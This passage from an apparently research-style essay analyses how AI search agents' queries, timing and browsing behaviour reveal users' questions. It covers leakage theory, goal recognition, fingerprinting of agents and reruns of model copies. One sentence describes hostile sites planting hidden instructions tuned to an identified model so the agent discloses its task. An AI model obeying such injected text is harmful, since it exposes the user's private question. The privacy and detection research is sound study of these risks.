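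How much those extra queries reveal depends on how different they are. When a search failed, people quickly changed approach, while agents often persisted with small rewordings. Models varied in how much they changed their queries. On a scale where 0 means two queries have the same meaning, the average change from one query to the next was 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4.1 Nano. Models that changed their queries more also tended to answer more questions correctly, so a better agent may reveal more with each additional query, even if it needs fewer of them.

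Despite their equal scores, people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. A fair comparison of leakage would therefore need the questions that both got right.

*Same Outcomes, Different Journeys* (Movin, Hauff and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 people with a GPT-5 agent on ten multi-step tasks in Spotify. The agent operated the app through its screen, tapping and typing as a person would. One task was to find the composer of the soundtrack for a Netflix series about chess and play the first track of the composer's newest album. The agent completed 56% of its attempts, and the participants completed 53% of theirs.

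The agent's first queries were much like people's. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the letters of two queries match, an agent's query and a person's scored 0.58 on average, and two people's scored 0.57. Queries from two runs of the agent were more alike, at 0.75. On the chess task, the agent typed phrases such as "chess netflix", while some participants already knew the series and typed "queens gambit". The agent's wording was closer to its instructions, so an observer could more easily have guessed the task from its queries.

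Their routes differed more. After a search, the agent searched again 48% of the time. It repeatedly took a few paths, such as from a playlist to an artist. Participants explored more, opening playlists, artists' pages and podcast episodes and playing what they found there. Spotify can record every route. The difference would matter more on the open web, where a search engine would log most of the route of an agent that keeps returning to the search box, but not the pages a person reaches by following links.

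The agent took a median of 11 actions, against 18 for the participants. It might have taken fewer if Movin and colleagues had let it use what it knew. GPT-5 could answer seven of the ten tasks without opening the app, so they instructed it to behave as if it knew nothing and excluded 11 of its 50 runs for breaking that rule. The excluded runs took a median of 7 actions. In one of them, the agent had to identify a New York Times podcast about pop music, and it typed the podcast's name, "popcast". Agents, like people, can skip searches for things they already know, which leaves gaps in their traces. A more knowledgeable model may therefore search less and reveal less, unless it searches to check what it already knows.

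### The pace of searching

In the DeepResearchGym logs, 56% of the gaps between queries in a session lasted ten seconds or less, and 89% lasted under a minute. Ning and colleagues contrast this with studies in which people trying to learn about a subject spent several minutes on a page, though time on a page isn't the same as time between queries. The gaps also include delays in the network and the agent's software, so they don't show how long a model took to choose its next query.

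Agents that work through a screen can be far slower than people. The Spotify agent took an average of 1,076 seconds per task, compared with 209 for the participants, mostly because the model and the simulated phone were slow to respond. An observer who expected every agent to be fast would have mistaken it for a person.

When queries come in quick succession, an observer can more easily tell which ones belong to the same task. Four queries on one subject within forty seconds are much more clearly related than four made between checking email and looking up a train timetable. This advantage disappears when many agents share a network address and search at the same time, because queries from different tasks then arrive seconds apart. The observer has to group them by subject instead, which is harder when an agent's plan covers many subjects than when it keeps rewording the same query.

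## When systematic coverage exposes a plan and when it hides one

A systematic search shows an observer how the searcher has divided up the task. It can also hide which part of the task mattered, because the searcher treats every part alike. Which effect is stronger depends on what the search covers and on whether each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

### One company or a whole industry

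Suppose a user is thinking of buying a small hotel company and asks an agent to research it. The agent searches for the company's owners, debts, lawsuits and largest contracts. Any one of these queries could come from a curious guest, but together they nearly reproduce the outline of the agent's report. An observer can also use the gaps in the list to guess what the agent will look up next.

Suppose the agent runs the same four searches on all 16 hotel companies in the region, although the user cares about only one. The observer learns the industry and the outline but not the company, because the queries would be the same whichever company it was. If the observer started with 32 equally likely industries of 16 companies each, its uncertainty was 5 bits about the industry and 4 bits about the company. The full sweep reveals the industry without reducing the 4 bits of uncertainty about the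 company, but it takes 64 queries instead of four.

Thoroughness can also make the user's purpose harder to infer. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who want to buy a company search for its lawsuits, but only 10% of people applying for a job there do. A given buyer is then eight times as likely as a given applicant to make that search. An agent that follows a standard outline might search for lawsuits for 95% of buyers and 90% of applicants, so the same query would reveal almost nothing about which of them is using it. This effect should appear whenever the agent bases its outline on the subject rather than on the user's reasons for asking.

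### What the next query reveals about the last answer

In these examples, the agent could have written its list of queries before it started. Many agents instead choose each query based on earlier results, so their queries also reveal something about those results. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) studies this in a simple mathematical model. A learner tries to find a number v* between 0 and 1 by repeatedly asking a database whether v* is at least some value. An observer sees every query but none of the answers, and knows the learner's method but not any random choices the learner makes. In one of the paper's examples, a firm tests prices before it launches a product. A competitor can discover the test prices by joining the surveys, but not how customers as a whole responded.

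Suppose v* lies in one of 16 equal cells, all equally likely, so the observer starts with 4 bits of uncertainty. The fastest method is bisection, which halves the remaining range with each query. If v* is 0.65, the learner asks four questions:

1. Is it at least 0.5? Yes.
2. Is it at least 0.75? No.
3. Is it at least 0.625? Yes.
4. Is it at least 0.6875? No.

The learner now knows that v* is between 0.625 and 0.6875. The observer sees only the four numbers, but the move from 0.5 up to 0.75 shows that the first answer was yes, the move down to 0.625 shows that the second was no, and the move up to 0.6875 shows that the third was yes. No fifth query shows the fourth answer, so the observer is left with two cells, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The first query leaked nothing, because every bisection search starts at 0.5, and the other three each leaked one of the 4 bits.

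The learner could instead ask about all 15 boundaries between the cells in a fixed order. The queries would be the same whatever the value, so they would leak nothing about it, but there would be almost four times as many.

Tsitsiklis and colleagues also describe a compromise, Replicated Bisection. The learner divides the range into L equal parts, runs a bisection search in the part that contains v*, and copies each query to the same relative position in every other part. With two parts, the learner in the example would ask about 0.5, then 0.25 and 0.75, then 0.125 and 0.625, and then 0.1875 and 0.6875. The observer sees two identical searches and can't tell which one is real. Applying the method to the 16 cells gives these results:

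| Identical searches (L) | Queries | Cells still possible | Bits leaked, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bisection) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 (the same as the fixed grid) | 15 | 16 | 0 |

A sweep hides the answer only if the agent continues to the end of the list, even after finding what it needs. Suppose exactly one of 16 companies has had a data breach, and an agent checks them in alphabetical order until it finds the right one. An observer who sees the session end can usually infer the answer from the last query. This search takes about 8.4 queries on average and leaks about 3.9 of the 4 bits, so it is slower and more revealing than bisection.

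### The cost of keeping an answer private

The learner must estimate v* to within ε/2. The observer succeeds by estimating it only to within δ/2, where δ is more than twice ε. A privacy level of L means, roughly, that the observer's chance of success must be at most 1 in L.

Under the formal definition from Tsitsiklis and colleagues, observed queries are private if covering the set of all values that could have produced them takes at least L intervals of width δ. They count intervals because the distance between the lowest and highest possible values can be misleading. If only two narrow intervals remain, an observer who picks one at random will be right half the time, however far apart they are.

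For 2ε < δ ≤ 1/L, and L of at least 2, the smallest number of queries N* that meets both requirements satisfies

max{log₂(1/ε), log₂(δ/ε) + 2L − 4} ≤ N* ≤ log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L.

Bisection alone takes log₂(1/ε) queries, so privacy adds at most 2L queries. Replicated Bisection requires many more, because it multiplies the number of queries by roughly L.

The method behind the upper limit begins with L pairs of queries spread evenly across the range, with the queries in each pair only ε apart. If v* lies between the two queries of a pair, the learner has found it and runs a sham bisection search in a randomly chosen part of the range, using coin tosses in place of answers. Otherwise, the learner runs a real bisection search for v*. In both cases the observer sees L pairs followed by one bisection search, and can't rule out that the search is a sham.

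For ε of about one millionth (2⁻²⁰) and L = 8, this takes 33 queries, compared with 20 for bisection and 143 for Replicated Bisection. But if all values are equally likely, the chance that v* lies inside one of the eight pairs is only 1 in 131,072, so an observer who assumes the bisection search is real will nearly always be right. The method meets the formal definition because it counts every possible value, however improbable. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a version in which the observer only has to do well on average.

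*Query Complexity of Bayesian Private Learning* (Xu, 2019) analyses that version, with v* equally likely to be anywhere in the range. As ε shrinks and the other two parameters stay fixed, the number of queries the learner needs approaches L log₂(1/ε). Against this more realistic observer, privacy multiplies the number of queries needed for a very precise search instead of adding to it.

To prove that no method can do better, Xu used a crude observer who ignores the order of the queries, picks one at random and guesses that v* is in the same region. This works because a learner can't locate v* precisely without making many queries close to it, at least log₂(δ/ε) on average within a region of width δ. If the learner makes N queries in total, the observer picks the right region with a probability of at least log₂(δ/ε)/N. Keeping that probability below 1/L requires at least L log₂(δ/ε) queries.

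In the bisection example, three of the four queries fall between 0.5 and 0.75, the quarter of the range that contains v*. The crude observer would therefore pick the right quarter 75% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Someone watching an agent's web searches could try a similar shortcut by counting which names and subjects come up most often, without reconstructing the agent's plan.

Xu, Xu and Yang (2020), in *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping*, found nearly exact limits for both versions of the model. When the observer only has to do well on average, the learner needs about

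log₂(1/(Lδ)) + L log₂(δ/ε)

queries. The two terms correspond to two phases. The learner first uses ordinary bisection to narrow the range to a width of Lδ. There is no need to hide these queries, because a guess within a range that wide still has only a 1 in L chance of being close enough. The learner then runs L identical searches to find the exact value. With ε = 2⁻²⁰, δ = 2⁻¹⁰ and L = 8, their limits put the minimum between 70 and 102 queries, well below the 143 for copying the search from the start.

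When the learner must instead keep at least L separate guesses possible for every value of v*, it needs about 2L + log₂(max{2⁻ᴸ, δ}/ε) queries. Xu and colleagues also cover searches for several numbers at once, where privacy takes fewer queries per number. A learner can leave an observer with 16 possible pairs of values by keeping only four values plausible for each number.

Real answers are often unreliable, so Xu and colleagues also let each answer be wrong with a fixed probability. A learner that has to be accurate on average then needs about L log₂(δ/ε) + log₂(1/ε) queries, up to a constant factor that depends on how often the answers are wrong. If the learner has to be accurate with a probability of at least 1 − 1/M, the first term becomes L log₂(Mδ/ε). The multiplier L still applies only to the later, more precise part of the search. The constants grow without limit as the probability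 of a wrong answer approaches one half.

In all these versions where the observer only has to do well on average, the precise queries near the end are the hardest to hide. The chat assistants' queries in Amani and colleagues' study became more specific from one round of searching to the next, so their last queries may also need the most protection.

### Inferring a goal from the cost of each step

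A different body of research takes the observer's side. Goal recognition is the task of working out what someone is trying to achieve from the steps they take. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, rank a list of possible goals by how well each one explains the observed steps. For each goal G and observed steps O, a planning program calculates two costs:

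- c(G,O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that includes the observed steps in order
- c(G,¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not

The difference is Δ = c(G,O) − c(G,¬O). The method then sets

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

and uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the probability that each goal had at the start. The parameter β measures how strongly the observer expects the searcher to avoid unnecessary cost. When β is close to zero, all goals explain the steps about equally well. When it is large, even a small detour counts heavily against a goal.

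Suppose an observer sees a single query, for the location of the hotel company's headquarters, and considers two goals equally likely. The searcher may only want to know who owns the company. That takes one query, and the headquarters query raises the total to two, so Δ = 1. Or the searcher may want a profile with the headquarters, owner and revenue. That takes three queries, or four if the searcher has to find the headquarters indirectly, so Δ = −1. With β = 1, the observer should give the profile a probability of 73%. With β = 0.2, for a searcher who often wastes queries, the probability is only 55%.

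Efficient searchers are easier to read in this model because they rarely take a step their goal doesn't require. A wasteful searcher might have looked up the headquarters for no good reason. Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe a related result by Tsitsiklis and Xu about a traveller trying to reach a secret destination in a network. An observer's chance of predicting the destination is inversely proportional to the time the traveller takes to get there.

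Ramírez and Geffner's main illustration shows how much β matters. A walker on an 11-by-11 grid takes an indirect route to one of six places, labelled A to F. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for A and 0.8 for C. With β = 1, those steps are about eight times as likely for a walker going to C as for one going to A. With β = 3, they are about a thousand times as likely. But the walker was going to E, which became clearly the most likely destination only after step 11. A high β would have made the observer very confident in C over A when both were wrong.

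In tests, the method did well with few observations. One test involved a hacker who might want to gain access to servers, vandalise them, steal information, or do some combination of these, with an average of 15 possible goals. When the observer saw only 10% of the hacker's steps, the true goal was always among those ranked first, and an average of 1.8 goals shared that rank. In another test, the observer had to guess which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks. After 10% of the steps, an average of six words tied for first. However, Ramírez and Geffner generated the steps in both tests from optimal plans, so the hacker and the speller matched the model's assumption about how efficiently people act.

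### When the observer is wrong about the searcher

An observer who overestimates a searcher's efficiency will be overconfident. In the hotel example, someone who used β = 1 for a searcher whose true value was 0.2 would be 73% sure of the profile when 55% was justified. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found that leading methods gave counter-intuitive results for people or programs that acted inefficiently. A later version, *Expecting the unexpected*, reports that even slight inefficiency causes the problem, although it may be noticeable only when the behaviour is highly inefficient. Their formula corrects for this by estimating how inefficient the searcher is and adjusting the observer's confidence to match.

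Agents waste queries. In the DeepResearchGym logs, about a third of the moves from one query to the next were repeats. An observer who assumes that every query was necessary would have to infer a goal that explains the repetition.

Failed plans can also mislead an observer. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) notes that its adaptation of the planning approach assumes every goal can still be reached from the current position, so it can't account for irreversible failures. A research agent can fail in a similar way if it confuses two companies with the same name early on and never notices. Its later queries might efficiently research the wrong company, and an observer who interpreted them correctly would still be wrong about what the user asked.

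The observer can also misjudge how hard the task is. If a fact takes five queries to find but the observer thinks it takes one, a focused search will look like a series of detours. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) adapts the cost comparison for observers with only an approximate model of the searcher's surroundings. It sets β according to the typical size of the cost differences, so that the observer's confidence doesn't depend on the scale of the costs.

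There is also evidence that efficient behaviour isn't always easier to read. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz in which people watched movements and guessed their goal. They often recognised the goal quickly when the movement was far from optimal, and took longer when it was optimal. This may be because an exaggerated swing to the left rules out everything on the right sooner than a direct path does. A search query that spells out more than it needs to could have the same effect, since the extra words are easy to add but rule out many other questions.

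*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well language models infer goals from observed steps in standard planning problems. The models tended to be overconfident when they had seen only a few steps, and they also made errors when most of the steps were visible. These tests did not measure how easily an observer can infer a model's own goals from its searches.

For a research agent, an observer could use proxy traces instead of a planning program. These traces would include the agent's usual repeats and detours, so the observer wouldn't have to choose a value for β. But the traces would still mislead the observer if they came from the wrong model, or if the user's files had led the real agent in another direction.

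### How web research differs

Xu and colleagues describe private sequential learning as "highly stylized" and advise caution in applying their methods to real systems. The biggest difference in web research may be that the first query can reveal most of the question. Bisection starts at 0.5 whatever the answer is, so its first query adds nothing to the observer's knowledge that the answer lies between 0 and 1. The first query about MediConn, however, named the company and its password policy. An agent that chose all its queries in advance would reveal nothing about the answers it received, but its first query could still reveal the question.

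A search provider also knows the results it returned, whereas the observer in the model never sees an answer. Another of Tsitsiklis and colleagues' examples is closer to the provider's position. A learner wants the best compromise between several objectives and privately weights each one by how much it matters. The database contains everything about the objectives except those weights. Similarly, a search provider may know the debts and locations of all 16 hotel companies but not how much the buyer cares about each factor. If the agent, after seeing these results, looks more closely at only the companies with low debt, the provider can infer that debt matters to the buyer.

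Web pages also reveal far more to the searcher than a yes or no. Two extensions of the model allow richer answers by having the learner search for the lowest point of a curve and receive its slope at each query. *Learner-Private Convex Optimization* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2021) studies exact slopes, and *Optimal Query Complexity of Secure Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Tang, Ho and Liu, 2021) studies noisy ones. A slope is still simpler than a web page, which might settle three sub-questions and raise an unplanned fourth.

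A web search also has no single position from which to judge what comes next. Masters and Sardina (2017) showed in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that an observer can rank a traveller's possible destinations from the traveller's current location, without knowing the route so far. An airport could therefore work out the rankings in advance and watch only the most revealing places. The latest query in a research session is a poorer guide because its meaning may depend on earlier ones, as with the MediConn query about malicious domains.

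The model also assumes that the observer knows the searcher's method, which Tsitsiklis and colleagues treat as a worst case. This would be unrealistic for a person searching the web, but it may be close to the truth for an agent that runs on a publicly available model with known instructions. Tsitsiklis and colleagues' private method works because it uses randomness to make real and sham searches look alike. An agent's random choices offer some protection, but ordinary variation in its wording isn't designed to do this.

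Agents have a practical advantage over people because they can run much larger sweeps. Researching all 16 hotel companies might take a person several days, while an agent could run the 64 queries in minutes. But if the agent then runs ten more queries on one of the companies, the observer will see which one the user cared about.

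## What regular wording and behaviour give away

An agent's regular wording can show an observer that a program wrote the query, and it can also state the question more fully than a person would. A tidy query such as "leading hotel companies in the region" may look machine-written but reveals little about intent. Much more is revealed by a query that names a company, a year and a lawsuit, even if its misspellings make it look human.

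### The same need in different words

A fair comparison of wording needs queries that people and models wrote for the same need. Much of this work comes from researchers who test search engines and want many phrasings of each request without paying people to write them. In a 2023 paper, *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues asked whether models could write them instead. According to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), which reviews this research, models could reproduce people's phrasings only "to a limited extent", but the two sets of queries retrieved a similar pool of documents. A search provider could therefore often tell from its results that two differently worded queries were about the same thing.

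Newer studies have conflicting findings on query length. In the chatbot conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80% of users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the resulting web queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The assistants therefore left out much of what users had told them, but their queries were still longer than a typical human search of two to four words.

The small open agents that Pezzuti and colleagues recorded did not write longer queries than people. In one question set, made up of queries that people had sent to Bing, the originals averaged 6.4 words and the agents' searches averaged between 6.2 and 7.0. In another set, whose questions combine several facts, the originals averaged 15.7 words and the larger Search-R1 agent's queries only about 8.4. If the agent was splitting each question into parts, an observer would need several queries to reconstruct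 it. The Bing average is also well above two to four words, so whether agents look wordy depends on which human queries they are compared with.

Models aren't always more specific than people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with language models playing users who ask for help. The people asked more specific questions in most scenarios, such as choosing gifts, but not when planning how to learn a skill, perhaps because beginners don't know what to ask. These were messages in a conversation rather than search queries, and a model playing a user has to invent its circumstances, whereas a research agent gets them from a real prompt.

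An agent's use of names depends heavily on that prompt. The MediConn agent was given the company's name and used it, while the Spotify agent was given only a description of the series and didn't type its title. The missing apostrophe in the participants' "queens gambit" is a small sign of a human, but the Spotify agent's "chess netflix" is no more polished. Models seldom make typing errors, so a misspelling should be fair evidence of a person. Correct spelling is weaker evidence of an agent, because search engines suggest corrections as people type.

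It is harder to judge from a single query how much an agent's queries vary. The Spotify agent's first queries were much like people's but even more like each other. An observer who saw only one could easily mistake the agent for a person, but might notice the regularity over many tasks.

### When regular wording reveals the question

The effect of regular wording on leakage is easiest to see from the query's side. If G is the question and Q the query, then

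I(G;Q) = H(Q) − H(Q|G).

The first term is how much queries vary overall, and the second is how much they vary when the question stays the same. Leakage is the part of the variation that reflects the question.

Suppose someone researching a hotel company has one of four equally likely questions: who owns it, how much it owes, who is suing it, or what its largest contracts are. An agent that always types the full question, in the same words each time, reveals which of the four it has, which is 2 bits of information. A person who types the full question half the time and only the company's name otherwise reveals 1 bit on average, because the name fits all four questions.

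Suppose the person always types a full question but chooses at random among five ways of phrasing it. An observer who recognises all 20 phrasings again learns 2 bits. Varied wording protects a searcher only if different questions can lead to the same query, or if the observer doesn't know how to interpret some of the phrasings. Regular wording can also protect a searcher. If an agent began every task with "[company] overview", its first query would reveal nothing about the question.

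An observer learns more from a full question than from two keywords because each constraint rules out alternatives. Suppose the observer is considering 1,024 equally likely questions about the hotel industry. If "hotel debt" fits 128 of them, it leaks 3 bits. If "total debt of [company] at the end of 2025" fits only two, it leaks 9 bits. Extra words such as "information about" rule out nothing, so query length is a poor guide to leakage.

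The first MediConn query reveals the searcher's intent mainly through "MediConn Solutions" and "introduction year", and would reveal almost as much without "stringent". If the company name were missing, the query could be about any company's password policy, and without "introduction year" the searcher might want to know what the policy required.

### What rewriting hides about the user

When an agent rewrites a request in its own style, it removes clues about the person who made it, such as the longer queries that Abu Onq and colleagues found among people over 50. If a 60-year-old and a 25-year-old each ask an agent for a chicken soup recipe, the search engine may receive the same query for both. Slang, regional spelling and second-language phrasing can also disappear.

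An agent's queries are more likely to retain facts about the user than the user's writing style. An agent looking for services near Thelma Arnold's home would still have to name Lilburn, and an agent could include a project's code name from earlier in the conversation in an otherwise standard query. Standard wording therefore protects a user more from an observer who studies writing style than from one who looks up names and places.

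### Recognising agents by how they use a page

Agents that operate a browser also have habits in how they type, scroll and click. Three studies from 2026 used these habits, as seen from the website's side, to tell agents apart. Their main measure is F1, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

*FP-Agent* compared seven browsing agents with 56 students on a test site. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source systems, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, split among three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum), and each student did every task three times. The site recorded 50 behavioural features, such as the time between keystrokes, and 418 browser features, such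 as fonts and screen size.

A classifier that used only behaviour had an F1 of 0.9994. Typing gave away a good deal:

- Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text. ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut for this even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.
- Claude normally filled in a whole field at once, but typed individual characters when its instructions told it to.
- Skyvern typed only the last 20 characters of a long text.
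- People typed more slowly and less evenly than any of the agents.

Browser features alone gave an F1 of 0.82, mainly because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude could look identical on the same computer.

The *FP-Agent* classifier detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only Manus and let the other six finish their tasks. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on these same agents. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so it probably blocked Manus because Manus identifies itself.

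*Whose Agent Are You?* tested six agents (AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT), 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. People and agents went through the same seven pages, and each agent did so 30 times. Behaviour alone was enough to identify every session correctly. Some of the differences came from how the agents read a page. For example, one button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

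Timing alone identified people much less reliably than agents, with an F1 of 0.54 for people and 0.72 to 0.95 for the agents. Encryption settings and request headers identified people far better, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95, but the participants all used a researcher's laptop, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the machine. After the researchers removed the features most likely to identify the source of the traffic, the scores fell to 0.84 for encryption settings and 0.94 for headers.

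In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model behind an agent from its actions. They ran 14 models in the same harness, the software that shows a model each page and carries out its actions. A script recorded the models' actions as they answered questions on Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. The researchers calculated 41 features from the recordings, such as the time before the first action and how widely the clicks were spread. The average F1 across models was 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The 96% in the paper's abstract is the score for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks.

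Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed that the site already knew the visitor was an agent, so they had no human participants. Identifying the agent's model took many recorded events, such as clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. A research agent that opens one report and leaves may not produce enough events for the site to identify its model.

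| Study | What it told apart | People | F1 from behaviour | F1 on a task or site missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | 7 agents and people | 56 | 0.9994 | 0.63 to 0.80 (new task) |
| *Whose Agent Are You?* | 6 agents and people | 30 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | none | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.41 to 0.56 (new task, same site); 0.26 to 0.30 (new site) |

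### Recognisable without being regular

Classifiers can score this highly even when an agent behaves differently each time. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the classifier recognised Browser Use in all 30 runs, although that agent varied more than any other in how many keys it pressed and how much it moved the pointer per session. Its speed also changed between runs. The researchers suggest that it may have refilled fields after mistakes, or that its model may have interpreted the same page differently each time.

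An erratic pace can help to identify an agent. ChatGPT had the most variable gaps between requests, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds, far longer than the rest. Timing alone identified ChatGPT more accurately than it identified any other agent. An observer may therefore recognise an agent easily but be unable to predict its next action, as inferring its strategy requires.

Making agents follow the same routine doesn't necessarily make them look alike. Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to shop by a fixed procedure that included starting with one short search and checking the results in order. The F1 of a classifier trained on the models' normal behaviour fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining the classifier on the new behaviour raised its F1 to 0.96, so the models still differed in how they followed the procedure.

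The fingerprints depend heavily on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a classifier on six models in one harness and tested it on the same models in another, its F1 was between 0.10 and 0.21, about what guessing would give. Training on both harnesses brought F1 back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. An observer therefore needs examples of the model running in the user's harness.

Models missing from the training data are another problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues measured how well a classifier could flag such a model as unknown, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most scores were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks because the classifier tended to mistake it for one from its training data.

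Behaviour also seems to contain some information about the task. When classifiers trained on one set of Wikipedia questions were tested on the other, their average F1 fell from between 0.75 and 0.79 to between 0.41 and 0.50, which suggests that the models clicked and paused differently on the two sets. An observer might be able to use these differences to guess what kind of task an agent has, but none of the three studies tested this.

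### From the agent to its question

An observer who recognises an agent learns nothing about the question if users choose their agents for reasons unrelated to what they want to know. Specialist products are different, because an agent built for legal research is probably working on a legal question.

Even when the agent's identity reveals nothing alone, it can help an observer interpret the queries. Let M be the agent, including both its model and its harness. If M is independent of the question G, then I(G;M) = 0, and

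I(G;T|M) = I(G;T,M) ≥ I(G;T).

An observer who knows which agent produced the trace T, and how that agent searches, will on average learn at least as much about the question from T as an observer who doesn't know the agent.

A query can reveal more to an observer who knows which agent sent it. Suppose a user wants either a full profile of a hotel company or just the name of its owner, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely. Two agents, X and Y, are equally common. Agent X starts a profile with a general search on the company, but searches for the owner directly if the user wants only the name. Agent Y starts a profile by looking up the owner, but starts the simpler task with a general search to check that it has the right company. A general search reveals nothing about what the user wants if the observer doesn't know which agent sent it. If the observer knows it was X, the user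 wants a profile, and if it was Y, the user wants the owner's name. The agent's identity also reveals nothing by itself, but combined with the query it reveals 1 bit. Real agents probably differ less, so the gain would usually be smaller.

The observer would identify the agent and then compare its queries with proxy traces from the same kind of agent. Knowing the product may not be enough. *Whose Agent Are You?* ran AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so its classifier told them apart by their software. But a user can run Browser Use with many other models, which may search differently.

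The observer also needs to see both the agent's behaviour and its queries, but a website usually has only the behaviour and a search provider only the queries. A search provider could have both if the agent opened the provider's results page in an ordinary browser.

Sharing an agent with many other people can make a user harder to identify. When people browse for themselves, their behaviour can give them away individually. *Whose Agent Are You?* cites a study of 150,000 people by Crichton, Cranor and Christin, in which users lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a browsing session. An agent's habits instead reveal which product is being used. *FP-Agent* puts the number of Claude for Chrome users at six million, so an observer who recognises that agent still needs about 22.5 bits of information to single out one user, if all are equally likely.

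How much of this anonymity remains depends on where the agent runs. In *FP-Agent*, most agents that ran on the tester's computer exposed its screen size and other settings to the site, which might help an observer recognise a returning user. Manus runs in the cloud, so the site saw the settings of the vendor's machines instead.

Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned that a hostile site could use a model's identity to attack it. The site's pages could include hidden instructions known to work on that model. If those instructions made the agent disclose its task, the site could learn the question without inferring it from the trace.

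## Why copies of one model can be predicted from each other

An observer who suspects that an agent is researching a hotel company's lawsuits can give the same question to the same model and check whether it searches in the same way. An agent without saved memory starts each run with no knowledge of earlier ones. Nobody can repeat the test with a particular person, because once she has finished her research she knows the answer, and a second attempt would leave a different trace.

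Game theorists have studied how this difference affects strategy. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out that one can run several copies of an AI or erase its memory, and that the AI may be unable to tell a good simulation from reality. Proxy traces also worked against people in the Tor experiments, but they reproduced Google's results pages rather than the person's choice of words.

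### Comparing a trace with reruns

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate questions and give each a starting probability. The observed queries will often suggest the candidates.
2. Identify the agent as closely as possible, including its model, harness and search tool.
3. Write a prompt for each candidate, run the agent on it several times and record the proxy traces.
4. Use the proxy traces to estimate how probable the observed trace is under each candidate.
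5. Combine these estimates with the starting probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Suppose an agent's first query is about a hotel company's lawsuits. The observer thinks the agent is equally likely to be asking whether the company treats its staff well or whether it might go bankrupt. The observer runs a copy of the model 20 times on each question, and 12 of the staff runs and 3 of the bankruptcy runs start with a search for lawsuits. The observer should then give the staff question a probability of 80%. If none of the bankruptcy runs had started that way, the observer still couldn't rule out the bankruptcy question, because a query with a 10% chance of appearing in each run will be missing from all 20 about 12% of the time.

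Word-for-word matching soon fails in longer sessions. If a rerun had an even chance of reproducing each of ten queries, it would reproduce all ten about once in a thousand attempts. An early version of Ramírez and Geffner's goal recognition method was similarly strict. It kept only goals whose optimal plans contained the observed steps in order, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). With such a rule, one odd query could eliminate the true question. An observer does better by comparing the queries' subjects or the sites visited, and allowing for some stray steps.

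A search provider can also test one step at a time. It gives the model a candidate question, the agent's real queries so far and the results the provider had returned for them, then records what the model searches for next. Each test starts from the agent's real search history, so an early difference between the model's queries and the agent's doesn't affect later comparisons.

Proxy runs cost little for short tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) puts the cost of three runs at $0.03 to $0.15 for a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine several facts. At that rate, 20 runs on each of 100 candidate questions would cost $20 to $100. Full research reports cost more, but the observer can reuse the proxy traces against everyone who gives the same agent one of those questions.

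### What makes a rerun misleading

The observer may guess the question correctly and still get the prompt wrong. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) gave one model the same 540 questions under five sets of instructions. One set told the model to use the complete question, word for word, in every search. Another asked for short keyword queries, and a third told it to split the question into parts and search once for each. Proxy traces made under the keyword instructions would look little like those of an agent that splits the question. (An agent that copies the whole question into the search box saves the observer the trouble of a comparison.)

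Predicting an agent's searches from a different model causes similar errors. On one set of hard search questions, *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that GLM 5.1 averaged 10.6 rounds of searching with 1.87 queries per round, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 31.8 rounds with about one query in each. Two models can also make a similar number of searches but go in different directions. On one question, GLM 5.1 made 38 searches and Kimi K2.6 made 37. GLM misread a clue and ended up with a Himalayan bird, while Kimi searched more broadly and found the correct answer, which was in Idaho.

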